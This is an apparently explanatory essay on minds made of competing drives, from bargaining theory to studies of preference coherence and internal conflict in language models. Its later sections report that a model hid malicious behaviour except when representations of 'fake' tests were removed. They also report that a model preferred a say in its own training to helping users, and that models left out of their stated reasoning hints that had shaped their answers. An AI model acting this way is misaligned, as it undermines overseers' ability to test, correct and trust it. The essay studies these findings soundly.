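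Suppose the first drive controls the next hour and the second wants it. The hour is worth between 0 and 1 to each drive, with all values equally likely, and only the drive itself knows its value. Each can give the other something both value equally, such as energy. Ideally, the hour would change hands whenever the second drive valued it more. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure achieves this if either drive can refuse to take part and nobody outside adds energy to the exchange, because a drive can gain by misstating its value.

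In the best procedure for this case, each drive names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the second drive's offer is at least the first drive's demand. The first drive asks for more than the hour is worth to it, and the second offers less. For example, a first drive that values the hour at 0.5 demands about 0.58, and a second drive that values it at 0.7 offers 0.55, so they don't trade and lose a possible gain of 0.2. In equilibrium, the hour changes hands only if it is worth at least 0.25 more to the second drive, and the drives miss about 16 per cent of the total possible gain.

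The result depends on when the drives can withdraw. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described a procedure that works if the parties commit before learning their own values. Each drive states a value *r*, the drive that states the higher value gets the hour, and each pays the other half the square of its own stated value, *r*²/2, whether it wins or not. A drive with true value *v* can expect to win with probability *r*, so its expected gain from stating *r* is *vr* − *r*²/2. This is greatest when *r* equals *v*, so each drive does best by stating its true value, and the hour always goes to the drive that values it more. If the second drive also pays the first 0.25 in advance, both expect to gain by signing. But if the first drive then discovers that the hour is worth 1 to it, it can expect only about 0.92 under the agreement and would pull out if it could.

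Parts of a mind may also have less private information than buyers and sellers do. If a designer can read each part's values directly, the parts don't need to report them. Private information is the most serious problem where long-distance connections between the parts are sparse, as Alonso and colleagues assume for the brain.

### Drives that expect different things

Suppose the first drive puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80 per cent and the second puts it at 20 per cent. They could agree to take X if it rains and Y if it stays dry. Each then expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, compared with 6 from a coin flip. Wentworth and Lorell mention that different beliefs may prevent the contract they describe, but also make bets like this possible.

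Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such agreements require of a machine that two people build to act for them both. If the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other, it must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. It must also shift priority towards whoever better predicted what the machine has observed. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities that the two people gave to everything observed so far, the weights change as follows:

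$$\frac{\text{new weight}_1}{\text{new weight}_2} = \frac{\text{old weight}_1}{\text{old weight}_2} \times \frac{P_1}{P_2}$$

If the drives start with equal weights, one rainy day changes them to 4 to 1. X then scores 4 × 10 + 2 = 42 and Y scores 4 × 2 + 10 = 18, so the merged mind takes X, as agreed. A second rainy day makes the weights 16 to 1. After eight rainy days and two dry ones, they are 4,096 to 1, and the first drive controls almost everything. Both drives agreed to this in advance because each expected to end up with more weight.

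*Servant of Many Masters* (2017), which Critch wrote with Stuart Russell, derives Harsanyi's fixed weights as the special case in which the parties share the same beliefs. Parts of one mind may be close to that case if they receive the same evidence and learn from it. After enough rain, the second drive would presumably expect rain too, and the weights would settle. If its beliefs can't change, as with a fear that evolution built in, the weights keep changing.

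Working out the terms also takes effort. The figure of 7/9 in the pizza contract depends on how likely each offer is, and the contract becomes harder to write if the offers are for particular swaps. Someone might accept a mushroom pizza in the hope of exchanging it with a vegetarian for sausage, but that pizza loses value as the evening nears its end. The contract would have to specify what to do at every moment and after every new piece of information. If working this out takes each person more than 0.048 points of effort, they are better off keeping their vetoes.

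### When the drives gain and the animal loses

So far, merging has been judged by the drives' own scores. But suppose the drives are hunger and thirst, and the animal does only as well as its worse-served need. The status quo is then worth 4 to the animal, while X and Y are worth 2 each. Both drives prefer the coin toss to the status quo, but either result would leave the animal half as well off, so here the vetoes protect it.

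Each drive pursues only a proxy, a stand-in for what the animal needs. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue that balancing several proxies tracks evolutionary fitness better than pursuing any one to excess. Separate circuits in the hypothalamus promote feeding, drinking and mating. The researchers describe the striatum, a region deep in the brain, as a "parliament" that arbitrates between goals, and addiction as the system getting stuck on one goal. Their paper responds to an article by Yohan John and colleagues, who see proxy failure as a risk for any system that pursues a goal through a measure of it.

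Kurth-Nelson and colleagues apply the same idea to groups, which do better when people first work on a problem alone and then combine their solutions. They also imagine a population of programs playing rock-paper-scissors. If every program plays rock, a mutant that plays paper takes over, then scissors replaces paper, and the population keeps cycling through the same three strategies. A diverse population forces its members to find better strategies. But these examples concern separate agents, so they give little support to the claim that one mind needs several goals.

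A single goal can also be balanced. If the designer knew that the animal does only as well as its worse-served need, they could design it to maximise the lower of the two scores, which would keep it at (4, 4) without any vetoes. So the case for several goals depends on the designer not knowing the right formula. A veto is then a crude safeguard, because it blocks good exchanges along with bad ones. If the animal's prospects depended on the sum of the scores, refusing the toss would lose it 4 points.

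### Agreement without merging

Sotala's essay tries to explain how people can act sensibly if their minds consist of subagents with different goals. Drawing on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, it describes subsystems that send bids for or against an action. The strongest bid wins, as with Selfridge's demons. Each bid reflects the subsystem's estimate of how likely the action is to help, and the brain gives more weight to urgent concerns such as survival.

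Suppose a bored person has a habit of checking their phone, which bids 5, and a plan to let their mind wander, which bids 4. They pick up the phone. If they then imagine the ideas they might have had, a subsystem that values creative work may add 2 to the plan's bid, so the plan wins 6 to 5. Neither the habit nor the plan has changed its goal. With practice, letting the mind wander earns rewards of its own and needs less support from that subsystem.

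Some subagents, which Sotala calls protectors, have something closer to a veto. The term comes from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a group of parts. In Sotala's example, Eric learned as a child that refusing requests was dangerous, so one protector makes him say yes to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, and a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Each protector compensates for the damage done by the last without negotiating with it, like the kludges in Ely's model. Therapy may help Eric by bringing back the childhood memory, so that his mind can recognise that saying no is now safe.

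According to Sotala, people change their behaviour when the mind as a whole thinks the change is probably an improvement, no heavily weighted protector opposes it, and they have enough slack in their lives to try it. This account fits many familiar experiences, but so does a simpler one with a single decision process. Sotala attributes stubborn habits to real uncertainty about whether the new behaviour is better, and a single process could be uncertain in the same way.

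The essay also cites a model by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues in which the brain tracks how reliable its habits and its planning are and gives control to whichever predicts better. This resembles Critch's rule, except that shifting control between habit and planning changes only how the mind pursues its goals, while shifting it between two drives changes the goals.

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems of humans and AIs, is interested in how an agent and its parts affect each other. In Filan's podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he contrasts a mind in which one part takes over and suppresses the rest with one in which each part benefits from belonging. He compares this to the difference between a cult, which takes agency away from its members, and a well-functioning family, which empowers them. He also gives the example of cancer, in which one part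 of the body stops cooperating with the rest.

The cult is a difficult case for the theory of merging. Its members' goals now match the cult's, so they approve of it. Similarly, a mind could give its second drive the first drive's goals, and X would then be worth 10 to both. Neither drive has lost anything by the new scores, but the second has fallen from 4 to 2 by the old ones. Harsanyi's theorem takes the members' utilities as given, so it doesn't distinguish a merger that the parts chose from a conversion that changed them. Kulveit thinks existing mathematics handles this badly. Theories of voting describe how members shape the whole, but they don't easily express what it means for a company to want more loyal employees. He considers the relation between a market and its traders an especially good existing model of influence in both directions.

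### One goal, a constitution or open conflict

A divided mind could end up with one fixed goal, keep its separate drives under a constitution (a lasting set of rules for deciding between them), or remain in open conflict. To compare these outcomes, suppose each of two days starts from (4, 4) and brings one option, which is equally likely to be X or Y.

A mind with a fixed goal accepts any option that raises the sum of the two drives' scores. Under a constitution that gives each drive a veto, the mind accepts neither X nor Y. A more flexible constitution tracks past gains and lets a drive use its veto only if it has gained less than the other so far. In open conflict, each drive loses 1 point a day pushing against the other, and neither gets its way.

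| Arrangement | Scores if X comes, then Y | Scores if X comes twice | Average for each drive | Average for the worse-off drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | (12, 12) | (20, 4) | 12 | 8 |
| Constitution with an account | (12, 12) | (14, 6) | 11 | 9 |
| Constitution of vetoes | (8, 8) | (8, 8) | 8 | 8 |
| Open conflict | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |

An observer could tell these apart. If X comes up a second time, a mind with a fixed goal takes it again, while one with an account refuses it because of what happened the day before. A mind in open conflict visibly wastes effort. By this test, Critch's agreement counts as a constitution because its effect depends on which drive's predictions have come true, even though the drives agreed to it only once.

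The fixed goal is best by the drives' own scores, so they would replace the constitution with that single goal if they could. If the animal does only as well as its worse-served need over the two days, the constitution with an account is best for the animal, but it would last only if the drives couldn't change it. Minsky guessed that evolution had put a similar restriction on us. He wrote that if the part of us that works could switch off sleep, we would quickly wear out our bodies. He concluded that evolution must have removed the direct connections that would allow this, which is why people have to motivate themselves by roundabout means, such as imagining that a rival is about to solve the problem first.

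## Whether language models' preferences grow more consistent with capability

A mind that had merged its drives would rank everything on one scale, but if its drives took turns, no single scale could explain its answers. This is easier to check in language models than in people, because a model can answer each question in a fresh conversation with no memory of its earlier answers, which lets researchers collect thousands of independent choices. They want to know whether more capable models choose more consistently, partly because a clever trader can exploit inconsistent agents.

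### Fitting one scale to thousands of choices

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 per cent and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They asked each question ten times and in both orders. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, an algorithm chose which to ask about, favouring pairs whose ranking was still in doubt.

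A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the method treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve with an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The chance that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a distance on the scale into a probability. Suppose a kayak has an average of 0.5, a gift of $500,000 has an average of 2, and each has a $\sigma^2$ of 0.5. The distance is 1.5, so the model should choose the money about 93 per cent of the time. A computer program searches for the averages and spreads that best match the answers.

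The researchers then checked how decisive each model was, how often its preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, and how well the fitted scale predicted choices left out of the fitting. The main text gives the number of models as 23, but an appendix lists 33. All are from 2023 and 2024, and they range from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores were more decisive and easier to predict, and cycles fell to less than 1 per cent of triples in the largest. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results.

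This is good evidence that the larger models had a stable ranking of these events. But many of the events differ so much that any sensible system would rank them the same way, with $500,000 above $10 and both above an asteroid. The link between the rankings and behaviour was weaker. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option just over 60 per cent of the time.

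### What a change of wording does

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o seemed to value one atheist's life as much as roughly ten Christian lives. A critic who repeated the experiment got a ratio of 5.9 with the original wording. When he changed the question to make clear that saving one group meant letting the other die, the ratio fell to 1.4, which may be no different from valuing the lives equally.

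The research team replied that they had chosen the original wording on purpose. They wanted the model to judge two pieces of news against an assumed baseline, not to choose which of two groups would die. That is reasonable to measure, but it is a poor guide to what a model would do if it had to choose.

The team had also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with seven languages, typing errors, different phrasings, different labels for the options, and long passages of software code before the question. The rankings barely changed. These results are compatible with the critic's because a ratio between lives is far more sensitive than a ranking of 500 events. The researchers fitted the value of saving $N$ people from group $i$ as $a_i \ln N + b_i$. If $a$ is the same for two groups, the number from group 1 worth as much as one person from group 2 is

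$$N = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

If $a$ is 0.2, a ratio of 5.9 requires a gap of about 0.35 between $b_2$ and $b_1$, and a ratio of 1.4 requires a gap of about 0.07. The fitted values run from about −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.28 would hardly affect the overall ranking, but it reduces the ratio by three quarters. Rankings across very different events are therefore more trustworthy than precise rates of exchange.

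The order of the options also affects the answers. When they have no clear preference between two events, GPT-4o tends to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick B, whichever event is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to answer with one letter. If it picks A in both orders, it has chosen each event half the time, and they record a tie. Recording ties made the fitted scale much better at predicting other choices, which supports their reading but doesn't rule out a weak preference hidden by a habit of picking A.

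Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised a similar concern in *Randomness, Not Representation* about surveys that try to measure a model's cultural values. They tested whether the results reflected the model or the design of the survey, and found significant limitations in the method.

### Choices that commit the model to a task

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) reported a test on 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and answered it, and in another, it picked one of two professional tasks and started work on it.

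More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between cycles and a general index of intelligence. Their preferences were also stronger. These results, from newer models and a better measure of preference, support the trend that Mazeika's team found.

Part of the trend comes from some models' habit of picking options by their position. If a model always picks the first option and the software puts each pair in a random order, its three choices among three questions amount to three coin tosses. Two of the eight possible results are cycles, so the model will appear to have cyclic preferences a quarter of the time, although by Mazeika's method it would appear perfectly indifferent. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position habits, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks it was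 only −0.25 among the 13 remaining models, which could easily be chance.

They prefer the results that include every model, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair for predicting whether someone could exploit a model, but a habit of picking the first option only makes it harder to tell whether the model has conflicting wants.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few cycles. On its index of transitivity, where 1 means no cycles, OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 70B scored 1, and the lowest scorer, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.957. But the models' choices between two options could shift when a third was available, which would not happen if they chose by a fixed scale of values with simple noise.

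### Making the good thing better

If a model prefers a 10 per cent fall in poverty to a new kayak, it should also prefer a 20 per cent fall to the same kayak. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models on this kind of consistency. They took statements from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. After checking the order of the versions, they kept 100 of these sets. They had the models compare every version with the same 30 other statements and collected 20 answers per comparison.

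A model passes for a given ladder and statement if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. Choosing successively better versions 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent of the time would count as consistent, but a single dip from 50 to 48 would not. The table shows how often models passed, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
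|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average score across all 16 configurations was 59.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60 per cent without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't come from size and that reasoning matters more. Reasoning clearly helped the GPT-5.4 models, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score.

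When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. They were also set to give their most likely answer each time, so chance probably explains few of the dips. A more plausible cause is that each new wording changes what the model attends to.

The test is very strict because one small dip fails a ladder, even if the model's choices otherwise rise steadily. On average, a smooth rising curve did fit the answers closely. But a model that always rejected the ladder's statement, however attractive it became, would pass every time. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from the bottom of the ladders to the top, so some of its high score may come from ignoring the improvements. The ranking of models is therefore less informative than the finding that all of them fail often.

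With reasoning, models passed 89 per cent of the time on statements about life and species, but only 43 per cent on religion and 39 per cent on personal freedom. Ajayi's team suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. People disagree about religion far more than about whether saving more animals is better, so a model that learned from all of them may not have one settled view.

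### Consistent answers from simple rules

A model can get even a perfect consistency score without weighing its options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested models' choices between short-term and long-term options. For horizons of one to five years, where a rational choice differs from copying the nearest familiar example, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and other large frontier models were 95 to 100 per cent consistent. Most open models with around 4 billion parameters or fewer scored under 50 per cent.

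The Claude models, though, seemed to follow a simple cutoff, choosing the short-term option if the horizon was under ten years. Beyond ten years, where the rule no longer helped, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose by position instead, but Opus 4.7 did not. A model following such a rule can appear to have a well-ordered scale within the range that a test covers.

Consistent preferences may also have little effect on effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes the models had ranked highly in exchange for better essays, translations and other writing. A panel of models then judged the writing without knowing what had been offered. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model or affect its behaviour elsewhere.

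### Systematic and random errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied the consistency of models' mistakes. They tested whether a model fails in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or differently each time. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance.

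For a multiple-choice question with four options, we can write the answer A as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. If $y$ is the right answer, $f$ is the model's answer on one attempt and $\bar f$ is the average of its answers, one version of the split is

$$E\,\lVert y - f \rVert^2 = \lVert y - \bar f \rVert^2 + E\,\lVert \bar f - f \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the systematic part and the second is the random part. The researchers mainly used a related formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, and found similar patterns with both. The table uses the simpler formula for three invented models that each answer the same question ten times. The right answer is A.

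| Ten answers | Total error | Systematic part | Random part | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A six times, B twice, C twice | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 70% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The third model has the highest random share, although it makes fewer errors of both kinds than the second. If a model gives the right answer a fraction $p$ of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, its random share on that question is $p$. So the random share can rise because a model is getting better and its remaining mistakes are slips, without its behaviour becoming more chaotic.

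*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar complaint, that the researchers called the random share "incoherence" and then drew conclusions that depend on the ordinary meaning of the word. In the discussion, a member of the team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. A revised version of the "Hot Mess" paper uses "error-incoherence".

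### Size, difficulty and length of reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, real software bugs and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. For the software bugs, they recorded which of a project's tests each attempt passed.

The random share rose most clearly with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. But models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which sorts questions by length, doesn't establish the cause.

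In a second comparison, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with longer reasoning than usual and those with shorter reasoning. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had a much higher random share. Question difficulty can't explain the difference, because both groups answered the same questions. Length still may not be the cause, because an attempt that starts badly may both run longer and reach an unusual answer.

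Asking a model to reason for longer didn't have the same effect. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself made answers less consistent, larger budgets should have increased that share.

In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on every group of questions. The random share of their errors also fell on easy general-knowledge questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest questions. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy, and Llama 3 models did not show it. The fall on easy questions might partly come from the answer key, which the researchers assumed was always right. If a few listed answers are wrong, a strong model that reliably gives the true answer looks systematically mistaken.

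They also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As network size increased, systematic error fell much faster than random error. Suppose a small network has systematic and random errors of 1 each, and a larger one has a systematic error of 0.1 and a random error of 0.5. Both errors are lower in the larger network, but the random share of the total has risen from 50 to 83 per cent. The researchers take this to mean that networks learn the right aim sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

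Averaging several attempts reduces random error but not systematic error. In the second row of the table, averaging ten independent attempts would cut random error from 0.56 to 0.056, and its share of the total error from 70 to 19 per cent. The researchers found this pattern when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first before trying again.

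Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI's failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks provide limited support for this prediction, since nearly all had a clear right answer that training also aimed for. The researchers accept that if training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve.

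### Why neither measures rival goals

The two lines of research can both be right because they measure different things. A chess player may have perfectly consistent preferences, always ranking a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and still make mostly random errors, blundering in a different way in every game. Better players might have equally consistent preferences and blunder less, but their mistakes in the hardest positions could still be hard to predict.

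Neither measurement shows whether conflicting goals caused the result. Suppose one part of a model aims to give the right answer, A, and another aims to please a user who believes the answer is B. If each part determines the answer half the time, half of the error is random by the formula above. If the second part always determines it, all of the error is systematic. A single process could also produce the first pattern if it were unsure of the answer, or the second if it were misinformed.

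A model can make consistent choices while weighing competing considerations on a single scale. Wang and colleagues found that models favoured questions where an answer could be very helpful, by about 204 points on a scale like the one for chess ratings, and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, by about 310. For a question with both features, the two effects would add up to about −106 points, so a model would choose it about 35 per cent of the time over a similar question with neither.

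The fitted scale can also hide disagreement between subagents. The trader described earlier has two subagents that agree A is better than A-minus but disagree about whether B is better than both. If each subagent answers half the questions, the trader always picks A over A-minus but picks B over either of them half the time. Mazeika's method could fit these answers almost perfectly by giving B a very wide spread, as if the trader were merely unsure how much it liked B.

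The check for cycles would do better. If a separate answer decides each pair, this trader produces a cycle a quarter of the time. A model with cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of triples could therefore have such an even split in at most about 4 per cent of them. That limits how widely two evenly matched subagents could disagree about the 500 events. The limit doesn't apply to subagents that take turns according to topic or wording, because one of them might answer every question in the test.

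*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) comes closest to testing for a divided mind. It concludes that several rankings predict one model's repeated choices better than a single ranking does. But a ranking is not necessarily a goal. A model might rank jobs one way when a question sounds like career advice and another way when it sounds like economics, without either ranking belonging to a part of the model that pursues it as a goal. Evidence for such parts would have to come from what happens while the model is producing an answer.

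## Competing processes inside single language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which rewards it for imitating all sorts of writers. They then train it to be helpful, to refuse dangerous requests and to succeed at tasks such as solving maths problems or fixing code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, this later training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

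Every stage of training adjusts the same parameters. Rewarding a model for answering some requests and refusing others could produce two tendencies that a borderline request triggers together, or a single tendency with a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Either could explain why a model answers a borderline question on one attempt and refuses it on the next.

A model with several objectives need not contain several agents. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic had the model choose between a change it had suggested in interviews, such as having a say in its own training, and helping or protecting a user. The model preferred the change 83 per cent of the time when the alternative was saving a user a few hours, but only 12 per cent of the time when it was avoiding a minor harm, such as an insulting message. These choices fit a single scale,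 on which the change ranks above a small favour and below preventing a small harm. The scale isn't fixed, though, because a plainer wording of the question lowered the 83 per cent to 59.

### Answer thrashing

The clearest example of conflict comes from the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card for the model (February 2026) describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning swings between two answers. In one transcript, the model had to find the area *S* of a triangle and reached the equation −½*S* = −12, which gives *S* = 24. It worked this out more than once but kept writing 48. It wrote that it was doing so by accident, suggested that a demon had possessed it, and finally derived 24 in one line and gave 48 as its answer in the next.

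According to Anthropic, the answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48. The model had memorised that answer, while its general skill at algebra still produced 24. Two tools that examine the model's internal activity supported this. One traced the written "48" to an internal feature that promotes writing that number and was already active while the model was reading the problem. The other, which describes internal activity in words, gave "the standard answer is 48" for the same stage.

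An invented example shows how the swings could arise. A model writes one word or number at a time and can't delete anything. Suppose that whenever it has to write the answer, the algebra gives 24 a score of 3 and the memory gives 48 a score of 4. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities then makes it write 48 about 73 per cent of the time. The mistake stays in the text the model is working from, and the model detects the contradiction and tries again with the same odds. If the memory's score were 8, the model would write 48 more than 99 per cent of the time, and there would be little swinging back and forth.

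The memorised answer persists even when the correct derivation is on the page, which could be the result of either a rival goal or a reflex. If part of the model were pursuing 48 as a goal, we would expect it to influence the argument as well, perhaps by finding a reason to double the result. In the transcript, each multiplication that the model writes out gives 24. The behaviour is more like the mistakes people make when they have to name the ink colour of a printed word. They sometimes say "red" when the word "red" is printed in green, and we don't take this as evidence of a rival goal.

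Later evidence from Claude Mythos Preview favours the reflex explanation. Anthropic found thrashing in roughly one training transcript in 10,000, about 70 per cent less often than in Opus 4.6. Some cases involved variable names in code, so wrong answer keys can't be the only cause. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour more broadly to memorised sequences. *Section 5*, an independent summary of the Mythos Preview findings, describes the model repeatedly writing 81.0 milliwatts even though it had identified 810 as the answer. The model usually recovered but occasionally returned an empty answer.

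Thrashing also comes with signs of distress. Across 40 examples from Mythos Preview, internal representations of stubbornness and outrage rose at the first wrong answer and fell when the model recovered. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic was active in many thrashing transcripts, but also in about 0.5 per cent of all training episodes, more than ten times the estimated rate of thrashing, so it isn't specific to this conflict. When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6, the model suggested that thrashing might be a bad experience because something outside its reasoning overrides what it has computed. The argument is understandable, but the model's ability to make it isn't evidence that the experience occurs.

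Anthropic's automated audits also score each model for "internal conflict", meaning signs of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values, in about 2,400 test conversations. Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, and according to *Section 5*, Mythos Preview scored lower than Opus 4.6. These scores depend on what the models write in the tests, so a model could score low and still contain a memorised answer that only one particular geometry problem would bring out.

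### A default to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a competition inside Claude 3.5 Haiku between answering a question and declining to answer it. When someone asks the model a factual question, a pathway that favours declining is active by default. If the model recognises the name in the question, other features suppress that pathway and allow the model to answer. It can name the sport a famous athlete plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about a person the researchers made up. When they artificially activated the features for a known name, the model confidently gave the invented person a sport.

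A language model can recognise a name without having the answer. In the table's invented scores, the score for declining starts at 3, and a familiar name lowers it by 4.

| Question | Score for declining | Score for the best answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sport of a famous athlete | −1 | 5 | Right answer |
| The sport of an invented person | 3 | 0 | Declines |
| A paper by a researcher with a familiar name, whose papers the model doesn't know | −1 | 1 | Guesses |

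Lindsey and colleagues found an error like the one in the last row. When they asked the model for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he hadn't written.

The two pathways favour incompatible actions, so they are in internal conflict, and one can suppress the other much as one module can block another in Brooks's robots. But this conflict doesn't require either pathway to have its own goal. If the suppressing features responded to whether the model had learned the relevant fact, instead of whether the name was familiar, the model would also decline to answer in the third case. Better information would therefore settle the conflict, as it would between habit and planning.

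The same study found that refusing a harmful request can compete with finishing a sentence. A reply could begin to comply and turn into a refusal only when the sentence ended, because the tendency to write grammatical text was stronger until then. The bad behaviour came from two tendencies that are each useful almost everywhere, so it does not show that part of the model wanted to do harm.

### A small shared workspace

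Other research suggests that much of a model's reasoning passes through a common channel. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal representations that a model could put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method measures how a small change in the model's internal state at one layer, $h_\ell$, affects its final state, $h_{\text{final}}$, at that point in the text or later:

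$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text, and the average covers a thousand varied prompts. The researchers can use $J_\ell$ to calculate which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce in general, even if the model never produces them in the current conversation.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the method picked out "soccer". When they replaced the representation of soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". They then split the representations of many concepts into a part inside this verbal space, which made up 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside the space moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in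 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the part outside it.

The model also uses information that doesn't enter the space. When the next word of a passage should have been an adjective, the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the space only when the researchers asked what part of speech came next. Like Kurzban's press secretary, the processes that produce the model's reports can lack facts that guide its behaviour, but in this case asking about the fact was enough to make it available.

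Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the processing outside the space to the brain circuits that adjust your posture as you read. The comparison comes from global workspace theory, in which specialised parts of the brain compete to place information in a shared store that the rest can use. Gurnee and colleagues found some competition for the space in language models, but no clearly separate specialists competing to enter it, and they don't claim that the models have the whole arrangement. A common format that many processes read and write makes a model more like a unitary system. It also gives the model somewhere to combine the time of the train with the time on the clock, which meets the need Fodor raised in his objection to modules.

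Two of their observations look more like a divided mind, though neither requires a second agent. When the researchers wrote the start of a reply that went against the model's preferences, "BUT" appeared in the space. The conflict there is between the model and words that someone else put in its reply. When they told a model to ignore a topic while copying out an unrelated sentence, the topic appeared more often than when they hadn't mentioned it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear think of one. The model has to represent the topic to follow the instruction.

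A third, more worrying result came from safety tests. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the space, and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. A single process that behaves differently when it detects a test would produce the same result, just as one driver may slow down only for speed cameras. The result therefore doesn't show that a well-behaved part of the model had been holding back a malicious one.

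### Reasons that leave out the process

If only part of a model's processing is available for its reports, we should expect some of its explanations to be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the total and another works out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The two pathways work together without conflict, but the model's explanation describes neither.

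The reasoning a model writes before answering can also omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

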